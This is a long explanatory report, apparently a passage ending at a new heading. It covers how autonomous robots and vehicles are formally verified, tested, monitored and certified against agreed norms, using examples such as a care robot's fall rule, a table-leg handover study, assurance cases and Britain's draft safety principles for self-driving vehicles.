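RoboChart is a graphical language for designing robot control software. An engineer draws the states a robot can be in, such as fetching ingredients or calling for help, and the events and time limits that move it from one state to another. A tool translates the drawing into tock-CSP, the notation that SLEEC-TK also uses for rules. A model checker then searches for a counterexample, which is a sequence of events that the design allows but a rule forbids.

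In *Toolkit for specification, validation and verification*, Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) used SLEEC-TK to check a design for ALMI against three rules. The software generates the checks from the rules and lists which ones pass. This saves engineers a difficult job, because writing complicated checks by hand takes a good understanding of CSP (*Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models*, 2026).

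A check of this kind found the late emergency call in Calinescu and colleagues' example, where ALMI finishes fetching ingredients before it deals with a fall. The model checker produces this counterexample:

| Minutes after the fall | Event | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Before | `MealTime` | The timer signals a scheduled meal |
| Before | `userOccupied.false` | The robot checks whether the user is busy and finds that they are not |
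| Before | `InformUser` | The robot tells the user about the meal, and a minute passes |
| Before | `FetchingIngredients` | The robot starts fetching ingredients |
| 0 | `HumanOnFloor` | The robot detects the user on the floor |
| 3 | `AbandonFetchingIngredients` | The robot stops fetching |
| 5 | `humanAssents.true` | The user agrees to a call |
| 5 | `CallEmergencySupport` | The robot calls, a minute after the four-minute limit |

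A tester who tried the robot only when it was idle would probably have missed the problem, because the robot normally responds to a fall at once. The model checker found the problem without anyone having to think of testing a fall during a cooking task.

The design has to let a fall interrupt fetching, so the diagram needs a direct path from the fetching state to the emergency response. If the later steps still took two minutes, a robot that stopped fetching immediately would call at minute 2, and one that took two minutes to stop would only just meet the limit. The engineers should also find out why asking for assent takes so long. A robot holding a glass jar can't respond immediately, because it should put the jar down before it turns round. The model should include the time this takes, and the engineers should then repeat the check against the revised fall rule.

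Once a design passes, existing tools can translate it into code, which reduces the risk that a programmer introduces a new mistake. But the proof covers only what is in the model. RoboStar, the York research centre behind RoboChart, has published a simple model of a dressing robot that describes the arm's movement only in broad terms. A proof based on such a model might show that the robot asks before it starts to move, but not that it avoids pulling too hard on a sore shoulder.

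The rule language also oversimplifies sensing. Getir Yaman and colleagues define a measure as a query whose answer is "always immediately available", although they note that a robot may have to infer distress from heart rate, facial expression and tone of voice. To establish assent, ALMI has to ask, wait and interpret the reply, and a proof that takes the answer as given won't show whether ALMI misheard a "no".

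### Three checks of one handover

Checks on the robot that passes a table leg to a person show how much the choice of method can matter. Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) checked the same handover by formal proof, simulation and physical experiment in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*. Before letting go, the robot must use its sensors to confirm the person's gaze, hand position and pull. The researchers wanted at least 95% of handovers to succeed for factory use and 60% for laboratory use.

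| Method | First result | What it got wrong or missed | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof on a probabilistic model | Almost 100% | Dropped legs, and sensor errors that waiting doesn't fix | 88.0% |
| Simulation | 80 of 100 | Dropped the leg too often, and left out the real sensor errors | 439 of 500 (87.8%) |
| Trials with ten people | 88 of 100 | A rare software crash seen only in simulation | No repeat |

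In the formal model, the person always did everything right and each sensor reading was correct 95% of the time. The robot could keep taking new readings for up to 100 seconds, so a wrong reading only caused a delay. The model also left out the possibility of the robot dropping the leg. The researchers noticed this only when they watched the simulation, where the leg kept falling out of the robot's hand. The simulation exaggerated the problem. The real robot dropped the leg in only 3 of 100 separate tests.

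In the trials, the robot dropped the leg twice, failed to register the person's pull seven times, and lost track of the leg's position three times. The researchers put the measured sensor errors into the formal model, but it still predicted almost 100% success, because the robot could keep trying. In reality, if someone pulled too gently, another reading wouldn't necessarily help. The researchers therefore allowed each sensor only one reading per handover, and added the dropped legs and the software crash, which had occurred once in 500 simulations. The chance of success is then roughly

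0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 = 0.880

for the pull sensor, the position sensor, the grip and the software. The robot therefore met the laboratory target but not the factory one.

The close agreement at the end is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had adjusted both the simulation and the formal model to fit the trials. The disagreements were more useful because each one exposed a wrong assumption. A team relying on the formal proof alone would have missed these errors and approved the robot for the factory.

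The methods also differed in which safety requirements they could test. The robot was supposed to start at a restricted speed but exceeded that speed in 20 of 98 trials and 63 of 500 simulations. The formal model did not include speed, so it could not reveal the problem. Another rule limited the speed of the robot's hand within 10 cm of a person. The simulated robot never came that close, but the real one did, and it stayed within the limit in all 90 trials that gave a result.

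The evidence is weakest for perhaps the most important safety rule, that the robot must not let go if the person isn't ready. The trials did not test it, because everyone was ready every time. The simulated robot passed in all 53 relevant cases, but the check assumed the sensors were right about whether the person was ready, so it could not catch a sensor error. The formal proof gave a probability of 1, but the person in the model was always ready, and the researchers set the rate of false "ready" signals to zero because none had occurred in the trials. None of the three methods showed whether the robot might drop a table leg on the foot of someone who had looked away. A few trials in which people deliberately looked away or let go, with a soft object instead of a table leg, would have been a better test.

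### Enforcing rules while the robot works

A runtime monitor is software that watches a working system and reports or blocks behaviour that breaks a rule. Farrell and colleagues describe one that checks the distance between a moving robot and a worker in a simulated warehouse. They also describe a debris-grasping space robot whose monitors detected faults that researchers had deliberately introduced. Physical tests of that robot revealed hardware limitations even where it had appeared to meet its requirements in simulation.

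A monitor is more useful if it warns people before the robot breaks a rule. For ALMI, an alert at minute 2 that the call will be late is much more useful than a report at minute 5. *Predictive Varanus* (2026) combines prediction with a check that the running system still conforms to its CSP model. *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Rafiq, Vazquez Flores and Calinescu, 2025) uses sensor data to keep updating the probabilities in a model of the dressing process.

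Enforcement goes further by changing what the robot does. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, built an enforcer for a robot that helps people with diabetes to exercise and follow a diet in a rehabilitation centre. It works in four steps:

1. A monitor turns sensor data into conditions, such as "the user is not exercising".
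2. The enforcer runs the rules as an executable model and works out which response they require.
3. An executor translates this response into tasks the robot can perform.
4. The robot's own planning software puts these tasks ahead of whatever it had planned.

The enforcer thus replaces the robot's plans when a rule applies, instead of inspecting every action and vetoing the bad ones.

De Sanctis and colleagues tested the enforcer with nine rules and 750 randomly generated combinations of conditions. It chose the expected response every time. The response reached the robot after 76 milliseconds on average and 104 at most. Running the rules took less than 2 milliseconds of this, and most of the rest went on passing messages and processing data. The time to run the rules grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but was still only about 15 milliseconds for a set as large as the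 biggest published one they considered, which has 39 rules for a car.

These delays are negligible for a rule with a four-minute limit. They would matter for preventing a collision, because the factory arm that moves at 5 m/s would travel 38 cm in 76 milliseconds. The measurement also stops when the robot receives the new task. De Sanctis and colleagues say that a robot must reach a stable state before it can safely change what it is doing, and reaching that state could take much longer. ALMI's call was late because of this kind of delay, so a fast enforcer might not have prevented it.

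The perfect score shows that the software applied the rules as written, but the rules may still be wrong. One of them covers a patient who has stopped exercising:

- Normally, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute's rest.
- If the patient did too few repetitions, the robot encourages them.
- If it has already encouraged them, it asks on its screen how they want to continue.
- If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

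The enforcer considers each exception only if all the earlier ones apply, as in Casadei and colleagues' version of the curtain rule. If a patient completes every repetition and then has a physical problem, the exception for too few repetitions doesn't apply, so the enforcer ignores the problem and has the robot show the next exercise. All 750 tests could still pass, because the researchers derived the expected answers from the same reading of the rules.

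De Sanctis and colleagues acknowledge that the robot's ordinary software should deal with severe physical problems. But the enforcer's tasks override the ones that software has planned, so an instruction to show the next exercise might replace a decision to stop. Anyone who builds such a robot should test this case. Four researchers who had published on SLEEC methods reviewed the rules, but a physiotherapist might have noticed the problem sooner.

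The tests also left out sensing. The researchers fed the conditions directly into the monitor, partly to keep the robot's sensors from affecting the results. If a real robot wrongly concludes that a patient has not asked to stop, the enforcer will enforce the wrong response and may override a better plan to do so. A demonstration on a humanoid robot used one rule and did not yet implement time limits, which are a large part of ALMI's fall rule.

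### How a perfect rule fails through perception

Suppose ALMI's fall rule is exactly what everyone wants and the software follows it without error. Suppose also that the robot detects 95% of falls and correctly interprets whether the person agrees to a call 90% of the time. These figures are illustrative, not measurements of ALMI. If the errors are independent, the robot takes the right branch of the rule in

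0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855

or about 86% of falls.

| Out of 1,000 falls | Number | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Fall detected, answer understood | 855 | Follows the right branch |
| Fall detected, answer misunderstood | 95 | Calls against the person's wishes, or doesn't call when they want help |
| Fall not detected | 50 | Nothing |

The more often a resident falls, the more likely they are to get at least one wrong response. In Fleming and Brayne's study, people who fell did so about four times in the year on average. With these figures, a resident who fell four times would have a 47% chance of at least one wrong response.

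ALMI's revised rule also checks whether the person is responsive, which gives the robot another chance to make a mistake. If this check is also right 90% of the time, the robot respects a conscious person's refusal in only 77% of cases (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90).

If the robot asked three times and went with the majority, it would interpret the answer correctly 97% of the time, and the original 86% would rise to 92%. This again assumes that errors are independent, but a robot that can't understand someone's accent, or can't hear a person lying face down, will probably make the same mistake all three times.

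An unwanted call also usually does less harm than failing to call for someone who wants help. A group could therefore require the robot to be more certain of a refusal than of a request for help, as long as residents know and accept this. SLEEC-TK's developers plan to let rules specify different responses for different levels of certainty. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) lists how to represent such uncertainty as an open question, with probabilities and fuzzy logic among the options.

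### Components that learn

Many perception errors come from components trained on data. For example, Calinescu and colleagues suggest using deep learning to judge whether a fallen person has responded. A RoboChart diagram can show when the robot uses a neural network, but not what the network will output, because the output depends on numerical values set during training.

Farrell and colleagues describe ways to analyse the trained network itself, either with solvers or by calculating the range of outputs it can produce from a range of inputs. An engineer might use these methods to prove that slightly dimmer lighting does not change the fall detector's output for a particular image. But large networks are hard to analyse, and many important requirements are hard to express mathematically. Nobody has a formula for "a person on the floor", so a proof about small changes to known images can't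 show that the detector will recognise someone under a blanket.

Engineers can also restrict what a system learns. For a robot that learns by trial and error, a "shield" blocks actions that would break a safety rule, both during training and in use. This guarantees compliance only if the shield has an accurate simplified model of the robot's surroundings, which is hard to produce. Calinescu and colleagues propose labelling the training data to show which behaviour complies with the rules, for example in falls with and without assent. This should reduce mistakes but can't rule them out.

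Predictions about people raise a similar problem. *FormIDEAble* (Lestingi, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2026) considers a rescue robot that finds a fallen person and can ask a nearby survivor to help or call a professional. A learned predictor estimates how likely the survivor is to agree. The software then looks for the strategy that uses the fewest resources while meeting a safety requirement, such as a required probability that help arrives in time.

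The guarantee depends on an accurate prediction. Suppose the robot must get help in time in 90% of cases, and asking a survivor works only if the survivor agrees. If the predictor puts the chance of agreement at 92% when it is really 75%, the software will approve a strategy that fails a quarter of the time. Lestingi and colleagues' design checks the predictor's accuracy and retrains it when accuracy drops, but some requests for help may already have failed by then. The predictor may also use demographic cues, and the people affected should have a say in whether it does.

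A more practical approach for now may be to write a contract for each component, stating what the component needs and what it guarantees in return. Farrell and colleagues describe a rover whose components have such contracts, so that engineers can check each component with the most suitable method. For ALMI, the contract might guarantee that the fall detector catches 95% of falls in a lit room within ten seconds. Engineers would test this on recordings of falls, and use RoboChart to prove that the rest of the design calls for help in time whenever the detector meets its contract. A care provider could also see from the contract that nobody has tested the detector in the dark, when a resident might fall on the way to the bathroom.

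## How certifiers use agreed norms

A certifier who receives proofs, simulations, trial reports and component contracts for a robot like ALMI still has to decide whether together they show that the robot is acceptable. The applicant usually makes that argument in an assurance case, which engineers call a safety case if it covers only safety.

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale fire, followed by offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988 and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017 (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*). Under this approach, the regulator sets a goal instead of giving detailed instructions, and the operator has to show that it has met the goal. This suits new technology, because detailed instructions soon go out of date, but it works only if somebody has settled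 what the goal is.

### Building an assurance case

The claim in an assurance case is a statement about one system, used for one purpose in one setting. The evidence is whatever supports the claim, such as test results. The argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim, usually by breaking the claim into smaller ones. A reviewer challenges the case by looking for ways the claim could be false even if all the evidence is true.

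Engineers often draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which researchers at York developed in the 1990s from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of informal argument. Porter, Habli and colleagues explain in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) that such an argument gives good reasons to believe its claim, but that new information can overturn those reasons.

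The short case below is for the robot that hands table legs to a person. Its results and 95% pass mark come from the trials by Webster and colleagues, and the rest is made up.

| Part of the case | Content | Possible challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | In this factory, the robot behaves acceptably towards the people it works with | What does "acceptably" mean? |
| First agreed norm: the definition | The robot lets go only when the person is ready, keeps to its speed limits, and hands over the leg reliably | Did anyone ask the workers what else matters to them? |
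| Second agreed norm: the pass mark | At least 95% of handovers succeed, and the robot never breaks a speed limit or lets go too soon | Why 95%? |
| Evidence | 88 of 100 handovers succeeded. The robot started too fast in 20 of 98 trials. | Everyone in the trials was ready, so nobody tested whether the robot lets go too soon |
| Third agreed norm: the remaining risk | The robot drops about 2 legs in 100. Workers accept this if they have safety boots and may refuse to use the robot. | Did the workers agree to this, or did their manager? |

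The case fails because the robot misses two of its pass marks and there is no evidence for the third. Under the researchers' laboratory target of 60%, the same robot would pass on reliability. If the group had also defined acceptable behaviour only as reliable handovers, the certifier would have approved a robot that started too fast in a fifth of its trials.

More testing could give a better estimate of how often the robot drops a leg, but it can't show whether a rate of 2 in 100 is tolerable. That depends on what the workers gain from the robot, what protection they have, and whether they had a real chance to say no.

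### York's guidance on safety

*SACE*, from the University of York, is a method for building the safety case of a whole autonomous system. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, divide the work into eight stages, and at each one the engineers also write the matching part of the argument:

1. Define what the system can do and its operating domain.
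2. Identify hazardous scenarios, including those that the system's own decisions could cause.
3. Describe how the system has to operate to keep those hazards under control.
4. Turn that description into safety requirements.
5. Show that the design meets them.
6. Find and manage failures that the design could introduce.
7. Show that the system stays safe outside its operating domain.
8. Verify the result.

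The seventh stage is easy to neglect. Suppose ALMI's designers assumed that the resident lives alone, but two grandchildren come to stay. The robot has to detect that this assumption no longer holds and do something safe, such as moving slowly or keeping its arm still.

SACE requires a definition of "sufficiently safe" but does not explain how to reach one. Hawkins and colleagues give good reasons why this is difficult. For example, people may tolerate less risk from an autonomous system than from an ordinary one, and someone has to weigh new risks against the benefits. The applicant has to argue that its definition is acceptable, but a company could still complete all eight stages carefully using a definition that nobody outside the company had discussed.

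AMLAS, the companion method, covers components that learn from data. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) sets out its six stages: defining the component's role, setting its requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it, and putting it into the full system. The paper's example is software that recognises road signs. If a car on a motorway reads a sign meant only for vehicles leaving at the next exit, it might stop on the main carriageway. The software would have recognised the sign correctly but misjudged where it applies, so a high score for recognising signs would not show that the car is safe.

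AMLAS mainly covers models that engineers train on labelled examples before use, not large language models. It would suit ALMI's fall detector. If ALMI used a language model to interpret what a resident said about calling for help, the applicant would need another method for that model.

Habli and colleagues give an example of how such requirements can be given numerical thresholds. A wildfire-monitoring satellite must detect 95% of the active fires its instrument captures, and the service must alert the emergency services within three hours of a fire starting. It may raise no more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month. Comparison with current practice is a simple way to set a threshold, but it assumes that people are satisfied with that practice.

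Paterson and colleagues report uses of AMLAS in healthcare, cars and aerospace, and *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) adapts SACE to trains still at the concept stage. York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy reports that regulators and governments use and recommend both methods. Much of this evidence comes from the methods' developers. It shows that teams can apply the methods, but it does not show that the resulting systems have fewer accidents.

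### Adding ethics to the case

Porter and colleagues' PRAISE pattern widens the claim from safety to ethics. They define using a system as ethically acceptable if nobody it affects could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. An objection is reasonable only if other people who are also looking for fair terms ought to accept it, so simply disliking the system is not enough.

The applicant lists the benefits, the remaining risks and the limits on autonomy for each affected group, and then compares them. Porter and colleagues work through an imaginary robo-taxi service in a city centre:

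- No group may bear only risks. Pedestrians who never use the service need some benefit from it, and taxi drivers who lose work need compensation, such as retraining.
- The service must not entrench existing inequalities, for example by being useless to disabled passengers or making affordable travel harder to find for poorer residents.
- Specialists and the affected groups discuss what remains. They go back and forth between ethical principles, their reactions to particular problems, and practical facts, and adjust the plan until nobody has to make an unpalatable compromise.

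The method also reveals problems that a hazard list would probably miss. For instance, a woman travelling alone at night might not want the taxi to stop for a drunken stag party, even if the detour is safe.

The last step is the weakest because some groups will never reach that point. Porter and colleagues also leave open what counts as an "undue" limit on autonomy and how to measure many of the harms and benefits. The robo-taxis were hypothetical, but *Ethics in conversation*, by Kaas, Porter and colleagues, has since applied the pattern to AI voice agents in healthcare.

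The BIG argument (balanced, integrated and grounded) combines these methods. It puts the ethics argument from PRAISE at the top, the safety of the whole system below it, and the safety of each AI model below that. A reviewer can trace a decision about autonomy or fairness down to the tests that depend on it. Habli and colleagues suggest that the SLEEC process could supply part of the ethics argument, using the dressing robot as their example. They concede that few practical methods exist for turning ethical principles into requirements.

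Another of their examples shows why a certifier should ask where a norm came from. In intensive care, the written procedure requires nurses to have a written prescription before they give drugs through a drip. In an emergency, a doctor may give the order verbally and write the prescription later. Software that always required the prescription first would follow the written norm but delay urgent treatment. The hospital has to decide which norm the software should follow before anyone can certify it.

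### UL 4600

UL 4600 is an American standard for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products, first published in 2020. It requires a company to produce a safety case and have it independently assessed. It lists many topics that the case must address, so the company is less likely to overlook one. It also requires indicators that show whether the assumptions in the case still hold once the vehicle is in use. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries in Texas, drew on UL 4600 for its safety case.

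Like IEEE 2846, the standard leaves others to choose the numbers. For example, it sets no maximum crash rate. It also has no requirements for the ethics of a vehicle's behaviour. Like SACE, it gives a certifier a thorough way to examine the argument, but someone else has to provide the norms.

### Reactions, rules and principles

Fisher and colleagues divide the machine's decisions into three layers that call for different kinds of checking. The table applies their framework to ALMI.

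| Layer | What it covers | Example from ALMI | What certification would involve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Moment-to-moment control, like an autopilot's | Stopping the arm before it hits someone | Simulation, physical tests, and mathematical analysis of a simplified model |
| Rules | Following explicit rules, like the rules of the air | Calling for help within four minutes of a fall | Rules precise enough for software to check, and a proof that the decision software follows them |
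| Principles | Unexpected situations in which the rules run out or may need breaking | The resident refuses a call, and then water starts pouring through the ceiling | An agreed order of priorities, with a proof that the software applies it or tests in difficult scenarios |

Fisher and colleagues illustrate the third layer with a drone that is about to crash. It can stay inside its permitted area and come down among people, or leave that area and come down on empty land. It should leave and tell air traffic control that it is leaving. A certifier can check this ranking of priorities mathematically if it is written explicitly into the software. If the priorities are only implicit in a trained network, the certifier has to rely on test scenarios, which can never cover every case.

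Fisher and colleagues suggest basing the requirements on how people qualify for the same job. A written exam works for pilots because they can't memorise an answer to every possible question, so they have to understand the subject. Software could store the whole syllabus and still be unable to apply it, so it needs to be tested in practical scenarios instead.

The certifier also has to consider abilities that examiners assume people have and so don't test. For example, a pilot's licence doesn't require the holder to notice that a wing has come off. In one case, an engine exploded and set off many seemingly unrelated alerts, but the pilot worked out what had happened and landed safely. Designers of an autonomous system have to plan explicitly for such "obvious" faults.

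Regulators should also specify how much work the system has to do. An automated air traffic controller could prevent every collision by keeping all aircraft on the ground. To rule this out, the requirements need to set a minimum amount of traffic or a maximum wait for take-off.

The framework helps match evidence to decisions, but Fisher and colleagues do not cover what makes a decision good. The principles layer also gives the machine the kind of choice that Townsend and colleagues reserve for people, so it seems best to keep this layer small. For example, once a group agrees that a smoke alarm cancels ALMI's ban on emergency calls, that conflict no longer calls for judgement, and engineers can prove that the robot follows the agreed rule.

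Some systems may not divide up this neatly. If a single neural network turns camera images directly into steering and braking, the certifier has no separate set of rules to inspect and has to rely much more on tests.

### Approval on roads, in the air and at sea

International approval of automated vehicles, aircraft and ships relies on norms that governments or their agencies have negotiated. The table compares this with approval in the British armed forces.

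| Field | Who wrote the norm | The public's part | How the applicant shows compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars: UN regulation on automated driving systems | Government representatives, with industry and other organisations taking part | Anyone can read the drafts, but governments represent the public | An audit of the company's safety management, a safety case, track and road tests, and reports from service |
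| Aircraft: EASA guidance | EASA, with advice from industry and researchers | Anyone may comment on draft rules | Evidence for each item in a list of objectives, including ethics and human factors |
| Ships: International Maritime Organization code | Member governments, with industry bodies and seafarers' unions as observers | None directly | A description of how the ship will operate, a risk assessment, tests, and approval by the country of registration |
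| British armed forces | Defence regulators and other military authorities | None directly, though Parliament makes the law | A safety case, certification, trained people, and a named person who accepts the remaining risk |

The draft UN regulation would extend international approval well beyond the lane-keeping cars that Regulation 157 covers. A UN working party agreed on the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the UN's main forum on vehicle rules for a vote planned for June. The draft's central norm is again the competent and careful driver, because governments can agree on that more easily than on a following distance.

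EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning distinguishes two kinds of human-AI teaming. In cooperation, the AI system helps the person reach their goal by doing tasks assigned in advance. In collaboration, the person and the system share a goal and can adjust who does what as the situation changes. Collaboration needs more evidence about communication, because a misunderstanding between pilot and machine could cause confusion like that at Überlingen. EASA proposed more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and invited comments. Most responses probably come from companies and professional bodies, since few passengers are likely to comment.

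European aviation has also relied less on assurance cases than other fields have. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) noted that EASA's machine-learning guidance at the time did not mention them explicitly, although NASA reports had recommended them for increasingly autonomous aircraft. A list of objectives is easier to audit than an assurance case, but an applicant can satisfy every item without anyone asking whether the items together make the aircraft safe.

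Under a timetable that the International Maritime Organization's safety committee set in 2025, governments would adopt a voluntary code for autonomous ships in May 2026 and a mandatory version by July 2030, which would take effect in January 2032. The code sets goals and leaves much of the detail to each country's maritime authority. It is already specific about one important norm, that every autonomous ship has a human master who is responsible for it, even if that person is on land. The 737 MAX crashes are a reason to ask what this master will know and have time to do.

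### Named duty holders in the armed forces

Britain's armed forces make particular people, called duty holders, responsible for risks to life. They adopted this system after a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had become a paperwork exercise. The people who wrote it assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they left about 40% of the hazards they listed unresolved.

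*Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?* (Spayne, Lacey and colleagues) describes how the Royal Navy divides responsibility for safety. Equipment authorities use a safety case to show that a ship or weapon is safe to operate, and training authorities make sure that the crew can operate it safely. Civilian driving has a similar split, with a certificate for the car and a licence for the driver. If the Navy wants to accept a risk for military reasons, a duty holder has to approve it, and more serious risks go to more senior people.

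An autonomous system doesn't fit either half of this arrangement. Its behaviour can be as hard to predict as a person's, but the people who train sailors have no expertise in checking a model's training data. Spayne and colleagues therefore propose a third test, in which specialists assess whether the system is "safe to operate itself safely". They were still checking this proposal through interviews, and it is not an established way to get approval. They also recommend asking first whether the task needs autonomy, and expect that some systems will never pass.

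In their example of what such a system might decide, a fire breaks out in a ship's machinery space. The ship's AI calculates that the engineers inside can neither put out the fire nor escape before it reaches a leaking fuel valve. The AI seals the compartment and removes the oxygen, which kills the engineers and saves the ship.

A human chief engineer might have made the same choice, and a court might later accept it. A duty holder gives the court someone to question, which is an advantage over a committee in which nobody feels responsible. But people still need to agree on the norm beforehand. The crew should know in advance whether the ship may make that choice, and the duty holder should have to defend the norm to them as well as to senior officers.

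Some military project teams are writing their own norms while they build. *An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system* describes one such project, for a drone that would help medics decide which casualties to treat first. This is a good time to write norms because the designers can still change the drone.

### Do assurance cases work?

People who write an assurance case usually want it to succeed, so they may look for evidence that supports the claim and overlook evidence against it. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists this confirmation bias among the main criticisms, along with poor guidance on building arguments, dependence on the culture of regulation, and difficulty in expressing uncertainty. The Nimrod case had this problem because the people who wrote it believed the conclusion before they began.

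*Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes two remedies. Whoever writes the safety argument records every serious doubt about it and how they resolved it. Someone also writes a countercase, which argues that the main claim is false. For the table-leg robot, a countercase might start by claiming that the robot lets go before people are ready. Its writer would look for a trial that disproved this and find none, a check that could take an afternoon and might prevent a foot injury.

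Independent reviewers help too, but they often have to find the argument in a case before they can assess it. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes cases that run to hundreds of pages. Case authors also tend to assume that reviewers know the system as well as they do. The paper explores whether language models could do some of the reviewing. They could probably find missing links and contradictions quickly, but they couldn't tell from the document that, for example, the night shift had not been consulted.

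There is little direct evidence that assurance cases make systems safer. Habli and colleagues, who develop the method, acknowledge that industries adopt it because it seems sensible, not because studies have shown that it works. A before-and-after comparison would be hard to interpret, because industries often adopt safety cases after a disaster, when they are also changing many other things. A more practical experiment would plant known flaws in several cases and compare how many of them reviewers find with and without a structured argument.

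Until someone does this, the best reason to require an assurance case is that it makes the applicant's choices visible. For example, it lets a reviewer dispute a 95% pass mark that they might never have noticed if engineers had only built it into a test script.

### Can a certifier judge ethics?

An engineer at an approval authority has no obvious right to decide how much a resident's refusal should count against the risk of a long wait on the floor. Much of the guidance, including SACE and UL 4600, leaves such questions to someone else. This is reasonable as long as someone does answer them. Otherwise, a system can be certified with the company's own answer built in, without anyone having examined it.

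The certifier can check that a body with the authority to settle the norm did so, that it consulted the people at risk, that the norm is lawful, and that the record includes the objections. If any of these is missing, the certifier can send the application back without resolving the ethical question. The certifier will still have to make some judgements, such as whether talking to six residents was enough, so it should publish its reasons.

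Porter and colleagues would give regulators a larger role. They suggest that a trusted regulator could give informed consent for people when getting it from them is impractical. That seems fair for pedestrians in a city, because no one could ask them all. It would be a poor reason to use a care robot without the resident's own consent, because the provider can ask the resident.

A certificate may also lead people to believe more than the certifier checked. The claim in PRAISE covers one use in one setting, such as taxis within a five-mile area, but an advertisement could easily shorten this to "certified ethical". Porter and colleagues discuss Munn's broader criticism that AI ethics principles are meaningless, isolated from engineering practice, and toothless. They reply that PRAISE defines its terms, gives people a place to argue about trade-offs, and would gain force as regulators adopt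 such frameworks. The last point depends on what regulators do. Assaad, in *Trustworthy Autonomy and AI in Safety-Critical Domains*, summarises a 2024 Australian defence workshop and points out that the law requires assurance of safety, but not yet of broader trustworthiness.

Assaad also describes a voluntary alternative. Australia and New Zealand have independent safety ratings for new cars. No law requires these ratings, but manufacturers compete to improve them. Separate ratings for privacy, respect for refusals and reliability would probably mislead people less than a single ethics badge, because a good score on one could not hide a bad score on another.

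An authority that issues a certificate should avoid the word "ethical" and list what it checked. A certificate for ALMI could state that the robot makes no emergency call for one minute after a responsive resident refuses one, that it may call after that, and that nobody has tested it with deaf residents.

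## How Britain is setting the standard for self-driving vehicles

In Britain, the Secretary of State for Transport will decide which self-driving vehicles may use public roads. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the minister to write down the norms for these decisions in a "statement of safety principles". The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make the roads safer than they would be without these vehicles.

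### What "careful and competent" means

The phrase "careful and competent" comes from the law on human drivers. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, a person whose driving falls below the standard of a competent and careful driver commits careless driving. If the driving falls far below that standard, and its danger would be obvious to a competent and careful driver, the offence is dangerous driving. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) describes the phrase as the legal benchmark for whether a person is driving safely. The standard is a minimum, and the law does not list the behaviours it requires. Magistrates or a jury decide what a careful and competent driver would have done.

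The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had considered three standards for automated vehicles:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault
- safer overall than the average human driver

*Automated vehicles* (2026), the Department for Transport's consultation paper on the draft statement, reports that everyone who responded agreed the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed beyond that. In January 2022 the Commissions recommended a law requiring ministers to publish a standard. The government of the day proposed that vehicles meet the standard people expect of human drivers. In its consultation, 56% of respondents supported this and 39% opposed it. The Act refers to the same standard but also allows a higher one.

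This standard is appealing because courts already use the phrase and it excludes the drunk and distracted drivers who pull down the average. It also avoids a weakness of the second option, under which a vehicle could pass even if it never avoided a crash that someone else caused. But a court judges one incident after hearing the evidence, while the minister has to predict how a machine will drive in situations nobody has seen yet.

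### The process so far

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 10 June to 1 September 2025 | The department calls for evidence |
| March 2026 | Researchers finish a report on public opinion |
| 17 June 2026 | The department publishes a summary of the evidence, the public research and the draft statement |
| 17 June to 9 September 2026 | Anyone can comment on the draft |
| Still to come | Parliament decides whether to approve the statement |
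| Second half of 2027 | The government expects the full framework to be in place |

The statement still appeared to be a draft at the end of November 2026. *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* (Salisbury, 2026) reports that MPs debated driverless vehicles on 25 November and that the Institute of the Motor Industry objected to an omission from the draft. Related rules were further along. In July the roads minister wrote to MPs about regulations that reserve eight marketing terms, including "self-driving" and "driverless", for authorised vehicles (Beyond the Vote, *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses*, 2026). In June the target was still late 2027, the same date a minister had given the previous December (Parallel Parliament, *Driverless Vehicles*, 2025).

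The call for evidence drew 80 responses, 15 from individuals and 65 from organisations. The summary of responses, the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), breaks down the organisations:

| Type of organisation | Responses |
|---|---|
| Safety and road user groups | 11 |
| Research, consultancy and professional organisations | 10 |
| Insurance | 9 |
| Trade bodies | 7 |
| Vehicle makers and technology developers | 7 |
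| Legal | 5 |
| Local government | 4 |
| Vehicle operators | 4 |
| Emergency services and police | 2 |
| Public sector | 2 |
| Highway authorities | 1 |
| Other | 3 |
| Disability groups, academia, local representative groups, vehicle supply chain | 0 |

No disability group replied, although several questions were about equality. Other respondents raised disabled people's concerns, but when groups like these don't reply, officials have good reason to approach them directly.

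### What the public said

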